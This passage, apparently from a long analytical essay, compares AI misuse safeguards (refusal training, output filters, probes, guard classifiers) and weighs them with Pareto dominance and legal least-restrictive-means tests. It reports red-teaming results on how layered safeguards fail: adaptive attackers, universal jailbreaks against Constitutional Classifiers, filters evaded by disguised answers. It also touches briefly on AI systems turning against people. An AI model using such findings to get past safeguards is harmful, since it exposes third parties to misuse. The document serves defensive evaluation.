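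| Correlation $\rho$ | Harmful requests that get through | What the filter adds to the model (20% alone) | What the model's refusals add to the filter (10% alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18 points | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 8% | 12 points | 2 points |
| 0.67 | 10% | 10 points | 0 points |

The correlation can't go above about 0.67 here, because at that point the model answers every harmful request the filter misses. Its refusals then add no protection beyond the filter's, even though it still refuses 80% of harmful requests. When one safeguard is stronger than the other, a correlation that sounds moderate can therefore mean that the weaker one is completely redundant.

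Correlated safeguards can still be worth combining, because an added layer helps whenever it blocks anything the existing ones let through. At $\rho = 0.5$, the filter stops 60% of the harmful requests that get past the model, compared with 90% of harmful requests overall.

The overlap also provides a backup, which marginal protection doesn't measure. At $\rho = 0.5$, either safeguard alone would stop the same 78% of harmful requests. A developer who tests the system with refusals switched off will see protection fall by only two percentage points and may conclude that the refusals do nothing. But if someone later finds a way around the filter, the refusals will be the only protection left.

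Karne's figures can be used to estimate $\rho$ between a real model and real monitors. For indirect requests, $\rho$ is under 0.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard, about 0.3 for Llama Guard 3 and between 0.4 and 0.5 for the three monitors that read Gemma's activations. The higher values for those three make sense because the same activations also determine whether Gemma refuses. Anthropic reports that its probes and its external classifier each catch things the other misses. This is compatible with Karne's figures, because a probe can add to a separate classifier even if it mostly flags requests the model already refuses.

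### Pairs of monitors on a fixed budget

Karne also tried combining monitors, flagging a request if either of two did. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless messages instead of 1%, because each monitor added its own false positives. With a threshold that also flagged 1.8% of harmless messages, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 requests, so most of the pair's apparent gain came from flagging more messages.

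When Karne held each pair of monitors to a total of 1%, all 21 pairs did worse than the best single monitor. When Karne averaged the two scores instead, one pair beat the best single monitor, missing 133. All seven monitors together missed 184.

He concludes that stacking fails because the monitors miss the same kind of request. His numbers only partly support this. Under the 1% limit, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together missed 163 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. If the pair's misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 149, only slightly fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The larger problem for this pair was that keeping the total at 1% required stricter thresholds on both monitors, so each caught less. A developer should therefore compare a pair of safeguards with a single safeguard whose threshold produces the same cost to users, rather than with that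 safeguard at its old threshold.

### Seven layers in front of one model

Nobody tried to get past the monitors in Karne's study, but Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against an automated attacker that adapts to the ones in use. The seven were two filters on the surface features of the text, a guard classifier, two probes, a standing instruction that encourages refusal, and a method that, like SmoothLLM, runs several altered copies of each request. The main model was Vicuna-7B, and the attacker tried three times to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

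A high correlation between two safeguards might only show that some requests are easy to get answered regardless of the safeguard. To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack more than once on the unprotected model and compared which requests succeeded. The correlation between runs was 0.62.

Among the 15 pairs that leave out the guard classifier, the correlation between two safeguards ran from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair could be shown to fail together more than two runs of the attack do, which have a correlation of 0.62. Five pairs were above that figure, but by at most 0.026, and the three comparisons behind it differed from each other by up to 0.094. The safeguards are still not independent, since independent ones would have a correlation near zero. Most of what they share is the difficulty of the requests, which accounts for 71% of the average correlation by one of the paper's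 two estimates. Replacing one mechanism with a more exotic one may therefore do little to reduce the overlap.

The results for whole stacks are easier to use:

| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard classifier alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

With the guard classifier already in place, adding the other six safeguards reduced successful attacks by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, and more than tripled over-refusal. Without the classifier, the six together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. A developer who had tested each of the six separately would have expected 47%, the share of attacks that got past every one of them in those tests.

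Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated over-refusal. The seven safeguards between them refused 60% of the harmless requests when tested one at a time, so a developer would expect the full stack to refuse the same share, but it refused 83%. No safeguard had refused the additional 23 requests by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these refusals to interactions, because the standing instruction and the altered copies change what the model writes, and therefore what the other safeguards judge. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398.

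Users lose fewer answers when the safeguards' mistakes overlap, because an engineer wrongly refused by two safeguards loses only one answer. If the seven safeguards had refused harmless requests independently, the expected share refused would have been 81% instead of 60%. Adding a safeguard that makes quite different mistakes improves protection but also refuses people whom the others would have served. In this stack, interactions between the safeguards cancelled out the entire benefit of this overlap.

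The guard classifier's value depended on the attacker. Against a different automated attack, with about a thirtieth of the search effort, the guard let through 19% of attempts instead of 3%. With no safeguard, 78% of these attempts failed, so the 81% failure rate that Alotaibi and Ahmed point out for the guard reflects about three points of added protection, which is within the margin of error. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker adapts to whatever it faces.

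On a second model, Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily, one of the probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but almost none of those would have worked anyway. A crude filter on unusual text blocked only 295 of the same prompts, but many of those would have worked. The filter therefore added more protection than the probe, despite its lower block rate.

Both models are small and date from 2023, and the harmful requests were all single messages from one collection. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna because it is weakly protected, and a safeguard that never fails gives no information about which failures it shares with others. The study doesn't show how the layers around a leading model would behave, and an over-refusal rate of 83% would be unacceptable in a real product. The finding most likely to carry over to leading models is that testing layers one at a time gives overly optimistic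 results, because it depends on layers affecting each other and not on the size of the model.

### Training the model for its filter

If safeguards affect each other, a developer can try to train a model to work well with its output filter. The usual way is to reward the model for answers that the filter lets through. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) argue that this backfires because the model learns to write answers that score just below the filter's blocking threshold, where the filter is most likely to block harmless answers and let harmful ones through.

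Their argument needs only three assumptions. As an answer's harm score $s$ rises, showing it becomes less valuable or stays the same. Blocking it becomes more valuable or stays the same. And the developer has set the threshold $\tau$ at the score where showing and blocking are equally good. A system that always takes the better action then has the value

$$U(s) = \max\{U_{\text{show}}(s),\, U_{\text{block}}(s)\},$$

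which is lowest at $s = \tau$ and never falls as the score moves away from it. An answer that is clearly harmless can be shown with confidence, a clearly harmful one can be blocked with confidence, and an answer in between is a gamble.

Ball and Haupt's method, Boundary Guidance, therefore rewards the model for keeping its distance from the threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the reward is

$$R = u + |s - 0.5|,$$

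where $u$ is a helpfulness score from another model. The unusual part is that a plainly harmful answer earns as much from the last term as a plainly harmless one, because the filter can be relied on to stop it.

They trained four models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, kept the filter in place and had GPT-4.1 grade the filtered outputs. Harmfulness fell for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B's average harm score, for example, dropped from 0.19 to 0.04. Helpfulness rose significantly for two of the models and didn't change significantly for the others. For at least those two, coordination improved both protection and usefulness, which changing a threshold can't do.

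The size of this gain is uncertain. Ball and Haupt compared their models with untrained ones behind the same filter, not with models given the ordinary refusal training they criticise, so the results don't show that Boundary Guidance works better than that training. They also report only one training run for each setting. The method needs a good filter, too. When the filter's score was the only reward, training Qwen2.5-7B with a weaker filter cut its helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10 on a scale from 1 to 4, while training with the original filter left it almost unchanged.

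Another variant of coordination backfired. It rewarded the model for answering harmful requests in more blatantly harmful ways, on the theory that the filter would catch those answers more easily. The filter missed too many of them. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models, and helpfulness fell for all four. It is also riskier to publicly release the weights of a model that leaves dangerous cases to its filter, because people can run the model without the filter.

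### Rivals and complements

Refusal training and output filtering are substitutes when both respond to the same feature of a request. This is clearest for blunt requests, nearly all of which the model already declines. A filter that reacts to the same alarming words adds almost no protection but produces false positives of its own. If a developer mainly worries about people who ask plainly for something harmful, one of the two at full strength is enough, and it should be whichever burdens users less.

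An output filter complements the model's refusals when it catches what they miss. A jailbreak can make the model comply, but the filter can still check the answer for dangerous content, however innocent the request sounded. This probably explains much of the drop in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, although a classifier on requests also contributed. The filter can fail when an attacker gets the model to disguise the answer, so Anthropic's later classifiers check the request and the answer together.

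For questions like the one about the login page, the developer could relax the refusals and rely on an output filter, because the danger depends on what the model finds. Stricter refusal training would turn away every engineer who asks, while a filter can block the serious findings and let the rest through. This works only if the filter is good and nobody can run the model without it. An engineer whose code has a serious flaw would still get no answer.

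To measure how much protection a filter adds, a developer can collect the harmful requests that its model answers, including those from attackers who know about both safeguards, and count how many the filter stops. It should also count the harmless requests that the filter blocks but the model would have answered. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's tests, the check on requests stopped 510 harmful answers and added 24 refusals of harmless prompts, while the later review of answers stopped seven harmful answers and added six such refusals. When two options add about the same number of harmless refusals, the developer should choose the one that stops more of the harmful requests the model would have answered, which may well be the one with the lower detection rate.

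## When is one safeguard better than another on every count?

Some choices between safeguards don't require a developer to weigh users against victims. Suppose that a model receives a million requests in a week, 100 of them harmful, and that its developer can install one of three safeguards (the numbers are invented):

| Safeguard | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests let through |
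|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 1,000 | 90 | 10 |
| C | 3,000 | 97 | 3 |

B refuses as many harmless requests as A and stops 30 more harmful ones. If only these two numbers matter, nobody has a reason to choose A, however much weight they give to users. Economists would say that B Pareto-dominates A, meaning that it is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. If $x = (x_1, \dots, x_k)$ lists a safeguard's losses, with smaller numbers better, then $x$ dominates $y$ when

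$$x_i \le y_i \text{ for every } i \quad \text{and} \quad x_j < y_j \text{ for at least one } j.$$

A and B each refuse 1,000 harmless requests, but B lets through only 10 harmful ones while A lets through 40, so B dominates A. C refuses 3,000 harmless requests and lets through 3 harmful ones, so neither B nor C dominates the other. Moving from B to C stops seven more harmful requests and refuses 2,000 more harmless ones, or about 286 for each extra harmful request stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm those seven requests would do.

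The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other available option dominates. Here it contains B and C. A developer should choose an option on the frontier, but dominance doesn't determine which one.

The frontier also depends on which options someone has thought of. Neither B nor C would dominate a safeguard D that refuses 2,000 harmless requests and stops 92 harmful ones. But a developer could use B for a random half of its users and C for the rest. This mixture would refuse 2,000 harmless requests and stop 93.5 harmful ones on average, so it would dominate D, provided that attackers can't keep opening accounts until they are assigned B.

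### Matching the thresholds

If A, B and C are classifiers, their rows in the table depend on the thresholds the developer sets. Suppose the developer lowers A's threshold until A refuses 10,000 harmless requests and stops 93 harmful ones. A then stops three more harmful requests than B, but it also refuses ten times as many harmless requests, so the higher count doesn't show that A is the better detector. A fair comparison sets both classifiers to the same false positive rate before counting the harmful requests each one stops.

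The dilemma between B and C may also result from where the thresholds were set. If B stopped 98 harmful requests at a threshold that refused 3,000 harmless ones, it would dominate C. If it stopped only 95 at that threshold, C would be the better choice for a developer willing to refuse 3,000 harmless requests. The developer has to test B at that threshold to know whether C offers anything B doesn't.

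Refusal training has no threshold to adjust. A developer can still compare it with a classifier by measuring how many harmless requests the trained model refuses and setting the classifier's threshold so that it refuses the same number.

Comparing two classifiers at a single false positive rate may not be enough, because the one that detects more at 0.1% can detect less at 1%. In their work on low-compute classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues also found the detection rate at any single false positive rate too noisy. They instead measured the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, with false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. A public product can hardly use a false positive rate above 1%, and the rates below that take up half the width of their scale, compared with a hundredth of an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%.

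By this measure, a classifier that retrained only the last layer of the main model did about as well as a stand-alone classifier that needed a quarter of the main model's computation. The reported figure for the retrained layer is about 4%, which is illustrative because the real figures are confidential. The retrained layer would dominate if it did as well at every threshold, but an area averages over thresholds and can hide a range where it does worse. Also, nobody had attacked either classifier directly.

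### Adding more counts

B may no longer dominate A if the developer counts other factors. For example, B is worse on the developer's own costs if it needs 50% more computation. It is also worse on how evenly refusals are spread if its refusals all fall on 20 virologists while A's fall on random users.

Dominance generally becomes rarer as the number of counts grows. If two safeguards never tied and their rankings on $k$ counts were independent, with each equally likely to win, the chance that one dominated the other would be

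$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2^{1-k}.$$

If two safeguards are equally likely to win on each count, and the counts are independent, the chance that one of them wins on every count is a half for two counts and a quarter for three. The six kinds of user cost, plus protection and computation, make eight counts, which lowers the chance to 1 in 128. Real counts aren't independent, since a better-trained classifier may well improve several at once, so the true chance could be much higher. Anyone who claims that one safeguard is better than another on every count should list the counts, because leaving some out makes the claim easier to support.

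### Four systems from one developer

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published by Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026, compares two designs, each set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The older design uses a pair of classifiers, as in the first Constitutional Classifiers, and the newer one is the exchange classifier.

They then paid outside testers to seek detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious failure of the safeguard if an automated grader judged that the safeguarded model had answered more than five of the questions at least half as well as a model without safeguards.

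The older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate, but used about 50% more computation. So even if the exchange classifier does protect better, it isn't better on every count once the developer's costs are included.

Fifteen failures are too few to show that it is real. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so with equal failure rates one would expect it to have 3.7 of the 15 failures. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

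$$\sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.245^k \times 0.755^{15-k} \approx 0.25,$$

or about one in four. The testers' own estimates of their time point the same way as the failure rates. Four attacks on the older design answered all eight questions and took 27 hours each on average, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. But that is a single attack.

The older design also guarded a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. Still, any extra refusals by Opus 4 would have made the exchange classifier look better.

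The two designs had equal refusal rates on the public chats, but on Anthropic's own traffic the older design refused 0.073% of requests and the newer exchange classifier refused 0.038%. On these figures, the exchange classifier was better for users and probably for protection, and its only disadvantage was that it needed more computation.

The researchers then reduced the computation with a cascade. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one, which makes the decision. A false alarm from the small classifier only leads to a second check, so the researchers could let it flag freely. In their final system, a probe replaces the small classifier and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the probe's score is combined with the larger classifier's.

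| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per million queries | Computation (older design = 100) | Anthropic's traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

On the last three columns, the cascade dominates the exchange classifier, although protection and refusals are practically tied and almost all of the gain is in computation. It did worse on another count, because testers took 33 hours on average to find its serious failures, less time than with the exchange classifier. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

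The final system uses about 1/40 of the exchange classifier's computation and about 1/29 of the older design's. It beats the older design in all three of those columns, but there were so few failures that a split this favourable would occur about one time in seven if the two protected equally well. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers, but the 0.073% in the table is a fairer baseline because it comes from the researchers' own version of the older design.

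The final system isn't better than the cascade on every count, because it refuses 1,400 more requests in every ten million. Cunningham and colleagues call it the best trade-off of the four, which is reasonable if an eightfold reduction in computation is worth those extra refusals. Its lower failure rate adds little to the case for it, because the final system would do this well about half the time even if the two were equally robust.

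Anthropic also changed the testing for the cascade and the final system, raising the top bounty to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions and giving testers sample questions with scoring guides. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the failure rates of the later systems aren't strictly comparable with those of the first two.

The probe may also have spread refusals less evenly. When the researchers set a probe and the stand-alone classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary chats, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. They give no figure and don't say whether this also happened in the final system, where the probe supplies 55% of the combined score. If it did, a chemist would have a reason to prefer the cascade even if both systems refused the same share of all traffic.

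### Do models that refuse more protect better?

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested whether models that refuse more harmless requests also answer fewer harmful ones. They measured over-refusal and harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer, in 21 models with public weights. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the answers.

On OR-Bench, a collection made up mostly of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models ($r = -0.032$). If refusing more went reliably with complying less, the correlation would be close to −1. Six of the models show how widely the results were scattered:

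| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama-3-8B refused 14 times as many harmless prompts as Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of about the same size, and protected no better. Only Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B are on the frontier. Each of the other 19 models is dominated by at least one of these two.

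The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, which refused far more harmless prompts than any other model and still answered many harmful ones. Without it, the paper's figures give a correlation of about −0.40. With 20 models, a correlation that size could still be due to chance, but it looks more like the expected trade-off than like no relationship. How often Airavata refuses harmless prompts also depends on the test, since it refused only 1.6% of those in XSTest.

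Measurement noise may also have hidden part of the relationship. When Al Hasan and Biswas repeated the grading with a second judge model, the two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.36). Random errors in either rate pull the correlation between the two rates towards zero.

Al Hasan and Biswas's results show that a high refusal rate is poor evidence of protection, which fits Karne's finding that a model's refusals depend heavily on wording. However, Al Hasan and Biswas go too far in concluding that over-refusal and harmful compliance are effectively independent.

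The 21 models differ in their training, so the scatter among them is like the gap between A and B. The audit suggests that different training could have made many of these models give fewer harmful answers and refuse fewer harmless requests, although it left out closed models such as Claude and Gemini. A developer that has already installed B and can only move its threshold must still refuse more harmless requests to reduce harmful answers.

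Two safeguards with the same overall rate of over-refusal can also differ in how evenly they treat groups of people. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

### A dominance claim with a count missing

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, September 2026) compares safeguards that caused similar amounts of over-refusal. It tests small additions to a model that leave its original weights unchanged and whose strength a developer can adjust while the model runs.

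The existing method, refusal steering, adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations. Researchers find the pattern by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. The new method, a constitutional adapter, is a small set of extra parameters. Lowet and Kurzeja trained it on about 18,000 documents, mostly stories, in which an AI acts according to written principles and which contained no jailbreaks. They also trained a control adapter on similar documents about doing careful work, with no ethical content, and subtracted it from the first to remove the effects of style and format. They built one kind of adapter that changes the weights and another that changes the activations.

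At their normal strengths, refusal steering and both adapters increased refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points on Qwen3.5-4B, the main test model. The table averages the paper's results over its attacks and, for the adapters, over three training runs:

| | No addition | Refusal steering | Weight adapter | Activation adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-message attacks that succeeded | 97% | 90% | 67% | 67% |
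| Single-message attacks that succeeded | 35% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Coding tasks solved | 46% | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| Tool calls correct | 78% | 77% | 64% | 65% |

At a similar level of over-refusal, the adapters reduced the success of attacks spread over several messages by about 30 points, compared with fewer than 8 for refusal steering. Two thirds of these attacks still succeeded with the adapters in place. The methods were closer on fixed single-message attacks, where the activation adapter had no advantage and most of the weight adapter's advantage came from one of the four attacks.

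Lowet and Kurzeja report that the weight adapter Pareto-dominated refusal steering against multi-message attacks at every strength they tested. This holds for the two measures they plotted, protection and answers to harmless prompts. But in their own tests of ability, the weight adapter cut the share of coding tasks solved from 46% to 25%, while refusal steering lowered it by only about two points. Neither safeguard dominates the other when coding is included in the comparison. A company that sells a programming assistant could reasonably choose refusal steering, despite its weaker protection.

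The similar over-refusal is an average over quite different results. The three training runs of the weight adapter raised refusals of XSTest's harmless questions by about 7, 16 and 35 points. The run with the most refusals also gave the best protection against multi-message attacks. Increasing the strength of either method increased both protection and refusals of harmless prompts. This trade-off between protection and over-refusal was clear within this one model, although it hardly showed up across 21 models.

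A written instruction to refuse harmful requests, placed at the start of the conversation, worked about as well as refusal steering against the short single-message attacks and added fewer refusals of harmless prompts. But its protection weakened as inputs grew longer, until the model did worse than with no instruction. A developer that tested only short prompts could easily have thought the instruction was better than the other safeguards on every count.

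These results come mainly from one model with four billion parameters. In three other model families, the effects were somewhat smaller and more variable. The researchers also did not compare the adapters with full-scale training on the same principles, and such training might make the adapters unnecessary.

### When developers choose efficiently

A developer that knows B dominates A may still install A. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses when this is likely in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In the model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it chooses the techniques that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. Better techniques push the frontier outwards, as the probe did by making classifiers cheaper to run. A developer that becomes willing to give up more usefulness moves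 along the frontier, for example from B to C. Shlegeris is mainly concerned with AI systems that turn against people, but the argument applies to misuse too.

He describes two situations in which the model works. In one, the developer shares the beliefs and values of the person who wants more safety, but the developer is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and would be dangerous if it caught up. This developer has good reason to get as much safety as it can for each sacrifice it makes.

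In the other case, the developer cares less about the risk but makes concessions to people who care more. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company changes its policies. If the company agrees to changes up to a fixed total cost and lets the employees choose them, they will pick the ones that they think reduce risk most for that cost. Because they work there, they can also check that the company keeps its promise.

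The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is safe. If a company wants to calm employees who have thought little about safety, it will look for the cheapest measure that does so. If it has to satisfy outside assessors, it will work on safeguards they can justify to their own audience. Lawmakers may require particular safeguards, but they have to choose them in advance, partly by how easily an inspector can check them, and companies may lobby to change the list.

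The same could happen with misuse. An assessor who ranked Karne's seven monitors on blunt requests alone would have put gpt-oss-safeguard last. A developer trying to please that assessor would then have had reason to install a monitor that misses more of the softly worded requests.

A law could avoid this by limiting the total risk and leaving the choice of safeguards to the developer. Shlegeris considers such a rule implausible for AI takeover risk. He expects companies to impose risks so high that a government that accepted his estimates would do something much more drastic than set a limit. If companies did pass a required risk assessment, he would almost certainly think the assessment was wrong. A limit on misuse seems easier to imagine, but it would be hard to enforce. Anthropic's four systems had between 1 and 13 serious failures each, too few for a regulator to tell reliably which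 of two similar systems was safer.

A choice of safeguard may be efficient only for the developer. When the developer's aims differ from those of the people pressing for safety, Shlegeris defines usefulness by what the developer values, which may not match the cost to users. Twenty virologists bring in little revenue, so a company could let most of its false positives fall on them and lose almost no money.

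Shlegeris advises people who press companies for safety to consider a measure's political feasibility as well as what it costs the company, including how easy it is to explain and verify, and who already supports it. He also favours techniques that still work when the company isn't sincerely trying to make them work. These considerations can justify asking for A. If outsiders can check that A is running but have to take the developer's word for B, A is better on that count and B no longer dominates it.

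## Should a developer always pick the least restrictive safeguard?

Pareto dominance leaves many choices open, so a developer who wants a stronger rule might borrow one from law. Courts and health officials often have to choose between measures that restrict some people to protect others. Many use the least-restrictive-means test, which selects the measure that restricts people least from among those that are equally effective. Without the condition that the measures be equally effective, the test would always favour having no safeguard, since that restricts users least.

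### Three versions of the test

American courts apply the test as part of strict scrutiny, their standard for laws that burden a fundamental right such as free speech. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive alternative would do so. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court kept on hold a law that threatened website operators with criminal penalties for letting children see certain sexual material. Parents could install filtering software instead, which would restrict adults far less, and the government had not shown that filters would work worse.

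European courts use a broader test called proportionality. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014), divides it into three steps and illustrates each with a German case:

- Suitability: the measure has to advance its aim. Germany once made people who wanted only a falconry licence pass a shooting examination. The country's constitutional court struck the rule down because shooting well does nothing for falconry.
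- Necessity: of two measures that advance the aim about equally well, the state has to choose the one that interferes less. Germany had banned sweets made of puffed rice so that shoppers wouldn't mistake them for chocolate. The court rejected the ban because a label would protect shoppers just as well.
- Balancing: the more a measure interferes with one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

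The least-restrictive-means test is the second step. A measure that passes it can still fail the third.

The public health version of the least restrictive rule comes from *Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002). It lists five conditions for a health policy that overrides values such as liberty or privacy: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification. In the paper's example of necessity, a policy of paying tuberculosis patients to finish their treatment takes priority over detaining them, other things being equal. Besides limiting restrictions on liberty, least infringement requires officials to intrude on privacy as little as possible and to disclose no more confidential information than they need to.

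Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that necessity and least infringement are one condition. If a policy is necessary because no equally effective alternative infringes less, then it already infringes least. The two can't be separated by saying that necessity concerns the kind of measure, such as a tax or a ban, and least infringement concerns its degree, because a difference in degree can amount to a difference in kind. For example, a tax of 1,000,000% on sugary drinks would work as a ban.

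### What the test decides

Let $r(m)$ be how much a measure $m$ restricts people and $e(m)$ how well it protects. Then $m$ fails the test if there is an available alternative $m'$ with

$$r(m') < r(m) \quad \text{and} \quad e(m') \ge e(m).$$

Alexy reads this test as a Pareto requirement, because switching to the alternative $m'$ would improve matters for one principle without making them worse for the other. That is why the test is so hard to argue with. As Borowski (2025) points out in *La ponderación de los medios alternativos*, a court need only ask whether the alternative restricts less and whether it protects at least as well. It doesn't have to decide how much restriction a given gain in protection would justify.

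The least-restrictive-means test is narrower than Pareto dominance, though, because it rules out a safeguard only if a strictly milder one protects at least as well. In the previous section's invented example, classifier B stopped more harmful requests than A and refused the same number of harmless ones, while C stopped slightly more than B but refused three times as many harmless requests. A is plainly a bad choice, but it passes the test because B isn't any milder. B passes too, and C passes because both milder options protect less. C would fail only if someone built, say, a classifier that stopped as many harmful requests but refused fewer harmless ones.

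If safeguards A and B burden users equally, a developer needs some other reason to choose the more effective one. Dominance provides one, and so does the idea behind Alexy's theory, that the law should realise each principle as far as the facts and the other principles allow. Safety regulation has a more practical version of this idea. According to Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. A developer that could install B with no more burden than A has not reached that point. German constitutional law also has a counterpart, which Borowski calls the prohibition of insufficient means, for rights that oblige the state to protect people.

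When the milder safeguard protects less, as B does compared with C, only balancing can decide. Alexy puts the balancing step into a formula:

$$W = \frac{I_1 \times W_1 \times R_1}{I_2 \times W_2 \times R_2}$$

Here $I$ is how seriously the decision would interfere with each principle, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the principles' weights in the abstract, and $R$ is how reliable the factual assumptions are. He suggests scoring a light interference as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. The first principle takes precedence if $W$ is above 1.

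He applies this to a case about a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, used a demeaning word for his disability. A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him damages, and the constitutional court treated that order as a serious interference with free expression. It considered "born murderer" a moderate interference with the officer's rights at most, because the magazine had given several people similar joke descriptions. If the other factors are equal, $W$ is $4/2 = 2$ and free expression takes priority. The court considered the word for his disability a serious interference, so $W$ is $4/4 = 1$, a stalemate, and it let that part of the lower court's decision stand.

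The scores represent claims that need supporting arguments, as Alexy himself stresses, so the formula alone wouldn't settle the choice between B and C.

### Slightly less protection, much less restriction

Equal effectiveness is rare. Even the puffed-rice case may not be an example of it, because a label does nothing for shoppers who don't read it. Borowski suggests treating the label as slightly less effective than the ban but much milder. He then asks what courts should do with alternatives of this sort, and gives an example on two nine-level scales:

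| Measure | Level of restriction | Importance of the protection achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The state's choice | 5 | 5 |
| Slightly harsher alternative | 6 | 9 |
| Much milder alternative | 1 | 4 |

Both alternatives look better than the state's choice, but the necessity step excludes them because one is harsher and the other protects less. Traditional balancing also excludes them because it covers only the measure the state chose, and a measure at level 5 on both scales passes.

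Borowski quotes a September 2022 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court began to close this gap. The court said that a necessary measure can still be disproportionate if a milder one is only slightly less effective. The passage doesn't mention alternatives that are slightly harsher but far more protective, and Borowski asks why they shouldn't count too. He also points out that this kind of balancing weighs the differences between measures, so for B and C, only C's extra refusals and extra catches would count.

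Public health ethics already has a looser rule. Allen and Selgelid quote an earlier framework by Nancy Kass, which requires the less burdensome of two options "assuming benefits are not significantly reduced". That seems closer to how a sensible developer would reason, but someone has to decide which reductions are significant, and that means judging how much harm is acceptable.

Borowski expects his proposal to change few court decisions. Courts allow legislatures some room for error in judging each measure, so small differences rarely affect the ruling. A developer is making the choice itself rather than reviewing someone else's, so it has no reason to ignore a small loss or gain in protection if it can measure one.

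### Burdens that move to other people

In April 2021, Germany passed a law, known as the "federal emergency brake", that imposed a night curfew and restricted private meetings wherever coronavirus infections exceeded a set rate. With some exceptions, members of a household could meet only one person from outside it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2021) upheld these rules and gave an unusually full statement of the necessity test. Under this test, a measure is unnecessary only if an alternative is equally effective, is less intrusive for the people it restricts and "would not impose greater burdens on third parties or the general public".

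Some challengers of the law had argued that the state should have regulated workplaces more strictly instead. The Court replied that this would have shifted burdens onto third parties, so it wasn't a milder measure in the relevant sense. Alexy reaches the same condition in a footnote. If the milder measure damages some third principle or goal, the choice between the measures has to be made by balancing.

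Suppose a developer stops blocking questions about login pages and instead warns hospitals to have their own pages checked every week, and patients' records stay just as safe. The engineers who use the model are better off, but the hospitals now pay for the checks, so under the Court's rule the developer can't call this a milder safeguard. The same applies if the developer keeps every conversation for monitoring instead of blocking some requests, and those conversations contain information about people who have never used the model.

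The Court's meaning of "third parties" would also include other users, so it is broader than the one used so far. A developer might retune its classifier so that false positives affect virologists instead of programmers. The new setting is less restrictive for programmers, but it shifts the burden to virologists, so the least-restrictive-means test can't justify the change.

A developer can easily count the same harm twice here. If a gentler safeguard lets more attackers reach the records, the harm to patients is already counted as lower effectiveness, so listing them again as burdened third parties would add nothing. The third-party clause matters when two safeguards protect equally well but the gentler one burdens someone else. The gentler safeguard then no longer counts as an objection to the harsher one, though the harsher one must still pass the balancing test.

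### Refusal or fallback?

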